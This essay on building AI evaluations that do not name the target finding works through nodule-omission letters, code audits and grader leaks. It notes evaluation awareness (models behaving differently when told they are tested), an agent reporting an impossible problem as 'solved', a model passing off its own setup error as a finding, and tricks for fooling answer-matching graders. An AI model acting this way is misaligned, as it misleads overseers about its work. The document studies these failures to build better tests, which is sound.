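Hinted questions are useful even when nobody will supply the hint in use, because they help explain failures. If a model leaves a nodule out of a discharge letter and also gets a direct question about follow-up wrong, it probably lacks the medical knowledge, and better instructions for the letter are unlikely to help. If it answers the question correctly, it more likely failed to notice the nodule or to report it.

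A low hinted score can also make an unaided test unnecessary. Only one of the eight models given the faulty OpenBSD function worked out the whole problem, so there would be little point in having the other seven search the entire operating system for it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that says no by default, since it may deny findings that it would mention in its own description.

Hinted questions are also quick to mark. A program can mark thousands of yes-or-no answers in seconds, whereas clinicians needed 24.5 hours to mark the typed answers in the 20-school study. Faster marking makes larger tests practical, and larger tests can detect smaller differences. A score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points on 1,000 questions, but 11 points on 50 hand-marked tasks. A tester checking whether a new version of a model is 5 points better than the old one needs something like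 the 1,000-question test.

A hint may not matter much if scores are used only to compare models. Hindsight in the case text raised the scores of six diagnostic agents but left their ranking almost unchanged. But a hint can also change the ranking, as when o4-mini went from last to second after a warning to check maths problems for errors.

### Which score for which use

| Use | Who supplies the hint | Score that predicts performance |
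|---|---|---|
| A doctor asks about a disease that the doctor suspects | The doctor | Hit rate and false-alarm rate on named-finding questions, with control cases in which a doctor also suspected the disease |
| Software runs a checklist on every record | The checklist | The same two rates, applied to the base rate among all patients |
| An assistant drafts a letter | Nobody | Unaided detection in complete letters, with the false-alarm rate |
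| An agent works alone | Nobody, unless its own software narrows the search | Success at the whole job, including what the agent does about the finding |

In the first case, most existing tests use controls that are too easy. Doctors ask about a pneumothorax when a patient is breathless or has chest pain, and many of the patients who don't have one have something else wrong with them. Most of the controls in *HalluCXR* were X-rays with none of the 12 findings, so a model could do well on them and still confuse a pneumothorax with other causes of breathlessness.

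Even with an expert's hint, a model can still have a lot to do. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) tested three models on 100 flawed Python functions and their repaired versions, as if a security auditor had already picked out a suspicious function. One flawed function checks whether a user may publish drafts. You can see the flaw only by reading the rest of the program, where anyone may publish and neighbouring functions check permission for the specific draft.

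When the models saw only the function, they judged both versions correctly in 19% to 26% of the pairs. When they could send a smaller model to fetch other parts of the program, they got 30% to 42% of the pairs right. But 26% to 55% of their correct alarms, depending on the model and the setup, came with a wrong explanation. An auditor who believed a wrong explanation would fix the wrong thing, so even a test for this use should score the explanation as well as the verdict.

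A checklist applies the same kind of question to every patient. The hit rate may be lower than in the doctor's case, because the disease is often less advanced in patients nobody suspects of having it. The base rate is also lower, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. The hinted score can't predict performance on findings that aren't on the list.

A model's score on questions that name the finding is at best a rough upper limit on how often it will mention that finding in a letter. In the nodule example, a model that scores 90% on the direct question could mention the nodule in 43% of its letters or in 9%.

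An agent working alone also has to act on what it finds, which Fable 5.1 failed to do when it reported the impossible beam problem as "solved". An agent that will have to search a whole program in use should also start with the whole program in the test, since Kawakoya and colleagues' agent did far better when it received the right files.

### Asking about everything

One objection is that if a model does much better when a question names the finding, software could name every possible finding in turn, and the model would never have to notice anything unprompted. A hospital could ask about 40 diseases for each scan, and a company could ask about each function in its program.

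This works for the hit rate. The problem is the number of false alarms, which depends on how rare the finding is. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

$$\text{share of reports that are right} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them faulty, and a model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If asked about every function, the model will flag an average of 4.5 faulty functions and about 500 sound ones, so less than 1% of its flags will be correct. On a test in which half the functions were faulty, about 95% of the same model's flags would be correct.

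Checking 500 false reports may still be worthwhile for an operating system that runs on millions of machines. A programmer who spends half an hour on each report needs about 250 hours to find four or five flaws, whereas reading all 10,000 functions at that speed would take 5,000 hours.

This approach is harder to defend in a hospital. If each of 40 questions has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a healthy patient gets two false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, 87% of healthy patients get at least one, and some of them would have unnecessary further scans or a biopsy. The approach is more reasonable for common findings, such as the lung nodules on 10% of emergency scans in the earlier example, where almost half of the alarms were correct.

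A second check can help a lot. If it removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the true reports, 5 false reports remain beside the 4.5 true ones, and 47% of the reports are right. If it removes as many false alarms but also discards a fifth of the true reports, 42% are right. For half of the reports to be right, the false-alarm rate after all the checks must fall to about the base rate times the hit rate, which here is 0.045%, or one false alarm for every 2,200 sound functions.

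Whether a check can remove 99% of false alarms depends on how it works. Some security systems run the program and try to trigger the suspected flaw. This rarely succeeds on a sound function, so the check removes most false alarms, but it also discards any real flaw the system can't trigger. A check in which a model only rereads the code is easier to apply to every kind of flaw, but it seems to be much weaker.

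### How many false alarms current models raise

In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) tested such a check on 200 faulty C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. A model first read a function, could search the rest of the program, and listed every statement an attacker might exploit. In a separate session, the same model looked for evidence on each suspicion and confirmed it, ruled it out or marked it as uncertain.

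In the first pass, all four models suspected something in nearly every repaired function, with an average of 3.9 to 6.1 suspicions each. The prompt had told them to hunt for candidates, so some excess was to be expected. The second check removed between 65% and 87% of these suspicions:

| Model | Suspicions in repaired functions, before and after the check | Exploitable statements found in faulty functions, before and after | Repaired functions still flagged |
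|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 772 → 104 | 173 → 92 | 23% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1,220 → 211 | 216 → 139 | 37% |
| Opus 5.5, highest effort in the check | 957 → 281 | 250 → 230 | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,020 → 360 | 233 → 177 | 61% |

Qwen 3.8 removed the largest share of false suspicions but also lost almost half of the statements it had correctly identified. Opus 5.5 kept nearly all of its correct ones but still flagged more than half of the repaired functions. If we apply these rates to the 500 false alarms above, Qwen's check would leave about 67 of them and Opus's about 147. Only about 3% of the remaining reports would be right in either case. (This is a rough calculation, because the rates are for statements and the example counts functions.)

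The actual false-alarm rates are also far higher than the 5% in the example. After both passes, Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of the faulty functions and 54% of the repaired ones. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3% of a program's functions were faulty, a developer would inspect about 20 flagged functions for each faulty one. If five in 10,000 were faulty, the developer would inspect more than 1,100 for each.

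That is probably too pessimistic. A repaired function is nearly identical to a faulty one, and often still contains the dangerous operation with a new safety check in front of it. Ordinary functions should be easier to clear, though this study didn't include any. A repaired function may also contain some other flaw, in which case flagging it is correct.

The study's more lenient scoring helps with the second problem. It counts an alarm on a repaired function as false only if the model describes the flaw that the repair removed. Judging by the published scores, Opus 5.5 described the removed flaw for about 9% of the repaired functions and correctly explained the flaw in about 84% of the faulty ones. The true false-alarm rate on repaired functions is presumably between 9% and 54%, because some of the other alarms will be wrong too. But even at 9%, a developer with five faulty functions in 10,000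 would have to inspect more than 200 reports for each real flaw.

Conventional code scanners are no better. In a comparison cited by Pinzger and colleagues, only 0.24% of the best scanner's reports matched a known bug. If 3% of functions were faulty, about 2.4% of the statements that Opus 5.5 confirmed would be right. That is ten times the scanner's rate, but the two tests differ too much for the ratio to mean a lot. Asking about everything can therefore help find flaws if someone has time to check the answers, but it is a poor substitute for knowing where to look when an agent acts on its own reports.

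### When the work doesn't name the finding

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about the same context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standard it sets for its staff.

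*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. None of the six models tested met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. If someone had asked whether the limit might have caused the failures, GPT-6 Astra might well have said yes, but nobody asked because nobody had noticed the problem in advance.

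The models did better on clearly defined tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. We would expect this if benchmarks help models by settling in advance what counts as an answer, which open-ended work doesn't do.

Hints are only one possible cause, however, and they may not be the main one:

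- Companies sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which could raise one model's index score more than another's.
- An index can hide differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that this earlier version of Astra led the index overall but trailed Fable 5.1 on software.
- Some of Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design, depend on taste and house style, which a hint about a finding would do little to improve.
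- With so few tasks and one attempt at each, luck could account for some of the 17 points.

In the November round, the models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so a second check in which a model judges its own reports may be unreliable.

To find out how much of the gap comes from hints, Epoch could repeat the research tasks with the important points named, for example by telling each model to check whether its output limit had caused any failures. If GPT-6.2 Astra then caught up with Fable 5.2, the models would differ mostly in what they notice or report. If it stayed 17 points behind, something else would have to explain the gap.

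## How do you write a test that leaves the finding unnamed?

Epoch AI could test models on its own work, where nobody had prepared the questions. But a hospital that wants to know whether a model will mention lung nodules in discharge letters usually has to build a test from old records. Someone has to know which records contain a nodule to mark the answers, and it is difficult to keep that knowledge out of everything the model reads.

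The procedure has six steps: state the claim, build the cases, write the requests, add controls, match the conditions of real use, and check for leaks. Published studies support each step at least in part, but some details are only proposals and are labeled as such.

### State the claim

*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) describes a procedure for testing apps that advise people whether to see a doctor. Testers begin by defining the intended use and the people the result should apply to. For the nodule test, the claim being tested might be: "When a doctor in our emergency department asks for a discharge letter after an injury, the model mentions at least 90% of the lung nodules that need follow-up, and recommends needless follow-up for at most 2% of patients without one."

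The tester also has to state in the claim what counts as success. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a language-model system reviewed the records of 277 British patients. It flagged 100% of the patients with a medication problem, but got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients. A tester who hadn't chosen between these measures in advance could report either one as the system's score.

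### Build the case from what was known at the time

The model should get the record as it stood when the doctor began writing the letter, including the notes, the blood results and the full CT report. The tester has to remove the real discharge letter and anything written later. Zhu and colleagues found in HindAudit that hindsight in the case text can make a diagnosis much easier. They recommend building cases from information documented when the patient arrived or, if that isn't possible, publishing a score on such information next to the main score.

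The safest test cases may be those that people wrote themselves to describe their own symptoms. For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), Kopka, Napierala and colleagues took 45 cases from an internet forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors. They corrected typing errors, standardised the units and left the rest alone. They also set quotas so that the mix of complaints matched what people enter into symptom apps.

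Laypeople, apps and language models were all more accurate on these posts than on an older set of cases written by clinicians, and different apps and models performed best. Realistic text is therefore not always harder, although the two sets also covered different complaints. Kopka and colleagues excluded posts longer than 1,000 characters or with too little detail, which probably made the set tidier than what real users write.

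Anyone who shortens a record or removes names from it should not know which finding the test targets. For example, one person could select the records, a second could prepare them under written rules without learning the target finding, and a third could write the answer key. This is a proposal, and the nearest precedent matches it only in part. In *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, different groups of family doctors wrote the cases, entered them into the app and classified them, and the doctors who classified the cases had not seen them before. But the writers presumably knew the answers, because they were producing cases for three chosen conditions.

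The evidence is better for separating the case from the answer key. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examines a program that matches patients with rare diseases to disease profiles in a database. Often the same publication had supplied both the patient's description and part of the profile. For the rarest diseases, the program ranked the correct disease first in 49.4% of cases, but only 25.6% after the researchers removed the shared source from the profiles. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of useful medical information, but a match is also easier to find when the description and the profile come from the same text.

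### Write six requests for the same record

The table below proposes a series of requests for the nodule case. The record stays the same, and each request gives away more than the one before.

| | Request | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write the discharge letter to this patient's own doctor." | Nothing about the nodule |
| 2 | "Is there anything of concern in this record?" | There may be a problem, and the user wants to hear about it |
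| 3 | "Is there any incidental imaging finding?" | The problem is on a scan and has nothing to do with the crash, which rules out the ribs |
| 4 | "Check the lung section of the CT report. Does anything there need follow-up?" | The location, to within a few lines |
| 5 | "Does this patient have a lung nodule that needs follow-up?" | The finding itself, so the model only has to look it up and judge it |
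| 6 | "Which follow-up does this patient need for a lung nodule: none, a repeat chest CT in 6 to 12 months, antibiotics, or surgery?" | The right answer, as one of four |

The first request should use the wording doctors use in practice. If the hospital's letter template has a heading for findings that need follow-up, the test should include that heading. If the template doesn't have one, adding it would be a hint.

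Every request also has to make sense for a patient without a nodule, so the sixth offers "none" and asks about "a" rather than "the" lung nodule.

The closest published test of this kind uses scientific papers. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, collected 31 manuscripts in which a peer reviewer had spotted a figure that contradicted the text. Six models reviewed the complete manuscripts, and the researchers changed the request one piece at a time:

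| Request | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Review the paper | 4.3% |
| Review it and check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| Review it, with the figure named but not described as wrong | 20.4% |
| Both additions | 17.2% |

Naming the figure was the only change that clearly helped. The instruction to check made no reliable difference, whether or not the request also named the figure, but a similar instruction raised o4-mini's score on flawed maths problems by 70 points. The results probably differ because a maths problem has only a few sentences to check, while half of these manuscripts had 17 pages or more. Testers should therefore order their requests by how much each one discloses and not expect the score to rise at every step.

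These percentages are probably too high. Two language models judged which reviews had identified the contradiction, and in a sample from a related run, two of the researchers both agreed with only 10 of the models' 19 acceptances. The comparison between requests still holds if the models were equally lenient with each request. The basic request contained the sentence "Do not assume the paper contains an error." Zhang and colleagues presumably added it to keep the request neutral, but it brings up the possibility of an error. A request for a discharge letter should leave out anything similar.

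A narrow request can also lower the score for other findings. When Shin added one question about a lung nodule to a general request for a report, four models almost never mentioned a more urgent finding in the same case. Requests 4 to 6 are therefore useful only for the nodule. If the record also mentions an adrenal mass, the tester needs a separate series of requests for it.

### Start each request in a fresh session

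If a model answers all six requests in one conversation, the earlier ones become hints for the later ones. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) had a model read five flawed chemistry reports and answer three requests about each in one conversation. The model found the target error in three reports at the first request and in all five at the second. The third request explicitly asked for a check of every line, but no target errors were left to find, so the result doesn't show how well that request would have worked on its own.

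A long conversation can also reveal that it is a test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), models played characters who answered a series of questions. One called it a "lightning round", and such remarks became stronger as the session went on. A tester should therefore use a new session for every request and turn off memory that carries over between sessions.

Only the request should change between versions of the test. *ProtoArena* (2026), a security benchmark with three levels of information, keeps the same target system, goal, grader and budget at every level. The budget matters because a model may reason less when a request looks easy, as some models seem to have done when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options.

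### Add control cases

A tester can make a matched pair by deleting the nodule from a real record or by inserting one into a record that has none. Both methods can leave traces. A later note may still mention a deleted nodule, and an inserted sentence may not match the radiologist's style. One solution, also a proposal, is to make half of the pairs each way, so that signs of editing don't always indicate the same answer.

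Some controls should be harder. For example, a record could mention a small calcified nodule that the radiologist calls benign. A model that recommends another scan whenever it reads the word "nodule" would fail this case.

Some studies already use matched controls. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) tests a system that reviews scientific papers. The system found 95.8% of the problems that researchers had inserted and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean versions. Shin's remedy, a second, open-ended review, produced a false alert in three of 24 controls but no false urgent findings.

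Zhang and colleagues didn't include corrected versions of their papers as controls. Two other models, which had not seen the answer key, judged that 22.6% of the reviews asserted some contradiction when the request gave no hint and 44.1% did when it named the figure. Some of the extra claims must be correct diagnoses, but without controls we can't tell how many of the rest are false alarms.

### Match length, clutter and base rate

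If a real medical record runs to 40 pages, the test record should too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered half as many questions correctly when the fact it needed was in a long text as when it was in a one-page text, so a short record could hide most of the difficulty. The record should also keep its normal results, old scans and minor abnormalities, because the model has little else to report if a nodule is the only unusual thing in it.

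If 10% of patients have a nodule, a test that matches this base rate needs about 1,000 records to include 100 nodules. A tester can use fewer records by including a higher share of nodules than occurs in practice, then calculating how many alarms would be right at the real base rate. But an agent that works through a queue of records in one session could learn that nodules are unusually common, so its queue should have the real base rate.

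This calculation assumes that the controls resemble the patients the model will see. In the British medication study, the system had a false-alarm rate of about 17%. But the researchers had chosen patients from a population of more than two million to cover a wide range of risks. The rate among ordinary patients could be quite different.

### Check for leaks

The tester sends a request without the record and checks how often the model still answers correctly. This check is most useful for requests 5 and 6, which a model can answer by guessing. If the model says yes to request 5 for most patients without seeing their records, its correct answers to that request are weak evidence of its competence.

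This check often reveals a large problem in image tests. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares models' scores with and without the images. In every combination of model and benchmark, the score without images was more than half of the score with them, although some of those points would be lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

The result can depend heavily on which model does the check. In *PathoJev* (2026), the smaller of two versions of a pathology model fell from 94.6% to 62.1% on one benchmark without the images, while the larger version fell only from 95.1% to 86.2%. A tester who had checked only with the smaller model would have missed most of the leak, so it is best to use the strongest model available.

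A missing image may itself change how a model answers, so Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the X-rays with grey noise and with a photograph of a cat. In a test that uses written records, the equivalent would be to substitute an unrelated patient's record.

It also helps to compare the answers question by question. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical exam questions, separates questions that a model gets right only with the image from those it gets right only without it. The difference between the two shares is the net benefit of the image. On questions with scans, commercial models scored 77.3% when given the scans and 68.1% on the same questions without them, a net gain of about 9 points. The scans may have helped on more than 9% of the questions, because the net gain subtracts those on which the scan misled the models.

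The tester shows several doctors each request without the record and asks what finding it is about. This check is a proposal, though Nananukul and Kejriwal did something similar when they had models guess exam questions from the answer options. Nobody should be able to guess the nodule from request 1, but doctors might guess it from request 3, because lung nodules are so common on chest scans that the phrase "incidental imaging finding" may bring one to mind.

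The tester can measure **word overlap** by counting how many sentences in the record share an important word with the request. If "nodule" occurs in one sentence out of 600 and "lung" in 12, request 5 leads the model straight to the right sentence, and request 4 narrows the search to 12. But the count misses synonyms. A question about a "spot in the chest" may share no word with the target sentence and still reveal nearly everything.

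The rest of the record may reveal the nodule even if the request doesn't. To check, the tester deletes the target sentence from every record and trains a simple classifier to tell the nodule cases from the controls. HindAudit's classifier, which uses words and two-word phrases, is a good example to follow. It ignores terms that occur in fewer than three texts and gives less weight to those that occur in almost all of them.

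The tester trains the classifier on four fifths of the records, has it make predictions for the rest, and repeats this until it has made a prediction for every record. If half of 200 records are controls, the accuracy should be about 50%, give or take 7 points. An accuracy of 65% would suggest that something else in the text, such as an order for another scan, reveals the nodule.

All versions of one patient's record have to stay in the same fifth of the data. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes a study of medical conversations in which two patients contributed two recordings each. If the researchers had split the data by recording, a model could have trained on one recording of a patient and been tested on the other.

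A classifier can find leaks that a model doesn't exploit when it answers without the material. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model only the text of visual questions. It scored about 25% on the multiple-choice part of the VSI-Bench benchmark and 24% on another benchmark, MMStar, both close to guessing. Training on other questions from the same benchmark raised its score to 39% on VSI-Bench but only 30% on MMStar. VSI-Bench had predictable answers. For instance, the right answer to more than half of its counting questions was "2".

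A third benchmark, MMMU, had the reverse problem. Training added almost nothing, yet GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images, probably from general knowledge. Both checks are therefore worth running.

When a check flags some questions, a tester can remove them and compare the result with removing the same number at random, as Brown and colleagues did. On VSI-Bench, one model scored 12.4 points higher with vision than without. Removing 54% of the questions with filters aimed at predictable answers widened this gap to 16.7 points, while random removal left it unchanged. Without that comparison, a tester couldn't know whether the choice of questions had widened the gap.

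### Two mistakes to avoid in a leak check

Both come from Zhu and colleagues' work. The first concerns removing the name of the diagnosis from a case. Many benchmark builders replace it with a placeholder, as *MMRareBench* (2026) does for some of its rare-disease tasks. When Zhu and colleagues did this, their classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. When they deleted the name instead, it was 49.5%.

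This is probably because the placeholders show how often and where the diagnosis appeared, which differs between diseases. Language models were hardly affected, but deleting the diagnosis is just as easy as replacing it and avoids the problem. Neither method removes words such as "melena" that point to the diagnosis without naming it.

The second mistake is to compare the raw probabilities of two classifiers. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether case summaries revealed more about the diagnosis than the patient's main complaint did. They trained one classifier on the summaries and another on the complaints, then compared the average probability each gave to the right diagnosis. The averages were almost identical, at 19.2% and 19.0%. But the classifier trained on the summaries was right 49.1% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the other.

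The summary classifier was right more often but spread its probability over more diagnoses. After Zhu and colleagues adjusted both classifiers so that their confidence matched their accuracy, the averages were 35.2% and 22.1%. They had preregistered the raw comparison as their main measure, so they had to report that the test had failed, though accuracy would have been a better measure.

### Does the test itself tell the model to look for problems?

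Even when the request is neutral, a model that recognises a test might mention a nodule it would have left out of an ordinary letter. No change to the six requests can rule this out.

In October 2026, Garg, Mitra and colleagues measured how far a notice about testing changes a model's answers. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), they gave four models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English and five Indian languages. Each request came with one of four notices or with none. These are the changes in refusals compared with no notice:

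| Notice | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Responses are logged, and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| A configuration tag marks a safety test | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| This is a scored safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

The second notice doesn't contain the word "test", but it raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than plain logging did. The models also refused more harmless requests, which is similar to raising more false alarms.

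Other models may react less. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 35 open models and finds a statistically clear effect in only 21 of 140 combinations of model and wording. Calling a request hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 points in some models, while calling it real or graded lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

These figures can't be used to correct a nodule score, because both studies measured refusals. A model told that it is in a safety test can more or less work out which behaviour will count, but telling it that someone will grade its discharge letter doesn't point it to nodules. Garg and colleagues also tested only open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off where available.

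A hospital can measure the effect in its own test by running request 1 on nodule cases and controls, with and without a notice that someone will grade the letter. If the notice raises the hit rate, the model evidently performs better when told about the grading. If nothing changes, being tested may not affect the model's performance, or the model may have recognised the test without the notice.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures how realistic a test looks by having a judge compare a test transcript with a real one and choose the more realistic. A judge who can't tell them apart will choose the test about half the time. The model also misbehaved in some of the study's real transcripts, which were included so that misbehaviour alone wouldn't identify the tests. For the same reason, the real records in a nodule study should include some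 with nodules.

Searching the answers for remarks about being tested can miss cases where the model recognises a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

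The most direct check is to look at real use. Once the hospital starts using the model, doctors can compare a random sample of its unedited letters with the patients' scan reports and count the nodules it left out. If the model omits many more than it did in the test, the test was too easy, even if no one can find the hint.

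## How do you score what a model catches unaided?

Suppose a hospital has built the nodule test and run it on 400 records of accident patients. In 200 of them, the cases, the patient has a lung nodule that needs follow-up. The other 200 are matched controls without one. The model gets each record twice, in separate sessions. The routine request is to write the discharge letter, and the named question is whether the patient has a lung nodule that needs follow-up. All the results in this example are invented:

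| | Named question | Routine request |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules caught, out of 200 cases | 180 (90%) | 96 (48%) |
| False alarms, out of 200 controls | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |

To arrive at the figure of 96, someone had to decide which letters count as catching the nodule.

### What counts as a catch

The nodule appears somewhere in 120 of the 200 letters, so a rule that accepted any mention would give a hit rate of 60%. But the family doctor who receives the letter has to learn that there is a nodule and that somebody needs to do something about it. A letter should count only if it states the target finding, treats it as important and doesn't bury it in a list of guesses:

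| What the letter contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "The CT also showed an 8 mm nodule in the right lung. Please arrange a repeat chest CT in 6 to 12 months." | Catch |
| "CT chest: three rib fractures, 8 mm right lung nodule, mild wear in the spine." | Miss, because nothing indicates that the nodule matters |
| "The shadow in the lung may be infection, scarring, fluid, a nodule or a tumour. Consider further imaging." | Miss, because the nodule is one guess among five |
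| "Please arrange a repeat chest CT in 6 to 12 months." | Miss, because the doctor can't tell what the scan is for |

In the example, 16 letters mention the nodule without treating it as important and 8 bury it, which leaves 96.

Researchers who grade radiology reports use similar rules. Under the grading instructions reprinted in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), a misjudged severity is a separate error from a missing finding. Models also list guesses in practice. In one case from *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), MedGemma described lung tissue compressed by a large pneumothorax as a mass or tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation.

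Graders will probably disagree most about letters that only imply follow-up. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a study of how physicians and models grade medical answers, the borderline cases were often plausible answers that left a detail such as the follow-up plan implicit. The hospital should decide how to treat such letters before anyone reads them.

The hospital also has to decide how precisely a letter must locate the nodule. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a textbook chapter on studies in which radiologists mark lesions on images, calls this a clinical decision. For a round lesion 10 mm across, it suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of the centre. By the same reasoning, the hospital might accept a letter that puts the nodule in the wrong part of the right lung, since the repeat scan would show it anyway.

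The same rule has to apply to the controls. A false alarm is a letter requesting follow-up for a nodule that the patient doesn't have or that the radiologist has called benign.

### Stopping a model from flagging everything

The 20 false alarms in the example are all about nodules. A model could also recommend follow-up for every cyst and worn joint in the record, and the doctor might then overlook the nodule.

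In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 of the errors but made 704 comments, about 70 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227 comments. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Litvak couldn't say how many of the other comments were wrong, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

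One remedy is to cap the number of passages a model can flag. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models look for the inserted error in 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers, with some papers used twice with different errors. A model could return at most ten passages, ranked by importance and limited in length. GPT-5's first choice contained the error 9% of the time, its first three choices 19% and all ten 39%. The cap also affected how the models compared with each other. Grok 4 did better than DeepSeek's model with one passage (8.8% vs. 5.9%) but much worse with ten (23.4% vs. 35.2%). The cap should therefore match the number of flags that someone will check.

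A cap gives a model no reason to stop early, since nine wrong flags don't lower its score if the tenth is right. Mentioning the cap in the request may also hint that there is something to find. For discharge letters, the hospital could instead count only the first three follow-up items, without telling the model.

Another remedy is to subtract points for false alarms. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* describes an observer who has to mark the sun's position through thick cloud. If every correct mark earns a dollar and wrong ones cost nothing, the observer will fill the sky with marks. If each wrong mark instead brings a one-dollar fine, the observer will probably make no marks at all.

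The penalty for a false alarm should depend on how much harm it does, and the tester has to apply it at the real base rate. On the test set, the named question catches 84 more nodules than the letters do and raises 40 more false alarms. If only 10% of patients have a nodule, it catches 42 more per 1,000 patients and raises 180 more false alarms. The named question is then better only if catching one more nodule is worth more than about four needless follow-ups.

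Someone also has to decide which of the extra flags are false. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review software, sorts their comments into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. It then divides the number of hits and valid suggestions by the number of noise comments. This is fairer than treating every comment about another problem as a false alarm, but it takes more work.

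Radiologists' free-response curves don't require a cap on the number of marks or a penalty for wrong ones. The reader marks every suspicious spot and rates how suspicious it is. Researchers plot the results for the highest-rated marks, then add the lower-rated ones step by step. The vertical axis shows the share of real lesions marked so far, and the horizontal axis shows the number of wrong marks per case. The curve for a reader who marks everything ends high but far to the right.

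*A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (Sun, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a variant whose horizontal axis is the share of healthy patients with at least one wrong mark. If we counted only marks for nodules, the curve for the discharge letters would end at 10% on the horizontal axis and 48% on the vertical axis, the same rates as in the table.

Sun and colleagues note that clinics usually have to keep false positives below a fixed level, so the hit rate at that level is a useful summary. Suppose the hospital can accept false alarms for only 5% of patients without a nodule. It would drop the lowest-rated reports until 10 of the 20 false alarms remained. If 80 of the 96 catches also remained, the hit rate at that level would be 40%.

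Letters don't come with ratings, so the tester would have to ask the model for them after the letter is finished, when the question can no longer influence what the model writes. The ratings are worth collecting if the hospital can choose how cautious the system should be, or wants to compare several models. If it has to use the letters as they are, the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and a count of the other needless follow-ups are enough.

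### Grading with a second model

The test produces 800 answers, half of them full letters. Doctors could grade them all, but most researchers now use a second model for this kind of grading. The second model is much more reliable when it is given the right answer.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes answer matching, in which a grader gets the question, the reference answer and the model's free answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Chandak and colleagues first tested it on maths problems that a program can mark. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the agreement between DeepSeek-V3's grades and the program's was 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer.

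When strong models graded harder questions that people had also graded, more than 80% of the mistakes they made without the reference answer were wrong answers marked correct. A grader without the reference answer is therefore likely to inflate the score.

These results apply to questions with one correct answer, and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their exam questions to get such a set. A discharge letter can be right in many ways, but the hospital can give the grader the target finding and have it answer yes or no to each condition for counting a catch. Specific criteria seem to help. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a grader with a list of criteria for each case had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave a general verdict.

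A vague letter might still fool the grader. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) had models pad their answers, offer several answers when unsure, or start with the right answer and then contradict it. These tricks mostly lowered the scores, but graders that could give partial credit were easier to fool. On one set of science questions, offering several answers raised the grade on 13% to 49% of questions with partial credit, while it turned a wrong verdict into a right one on at most 9% with yes-or-no grading. The comparison is a little unfair because any rise, however small, counted under partial credit. One small grader, Gemma-2-2B, was so lenient that it sometimes marked every answer in a set as correct.

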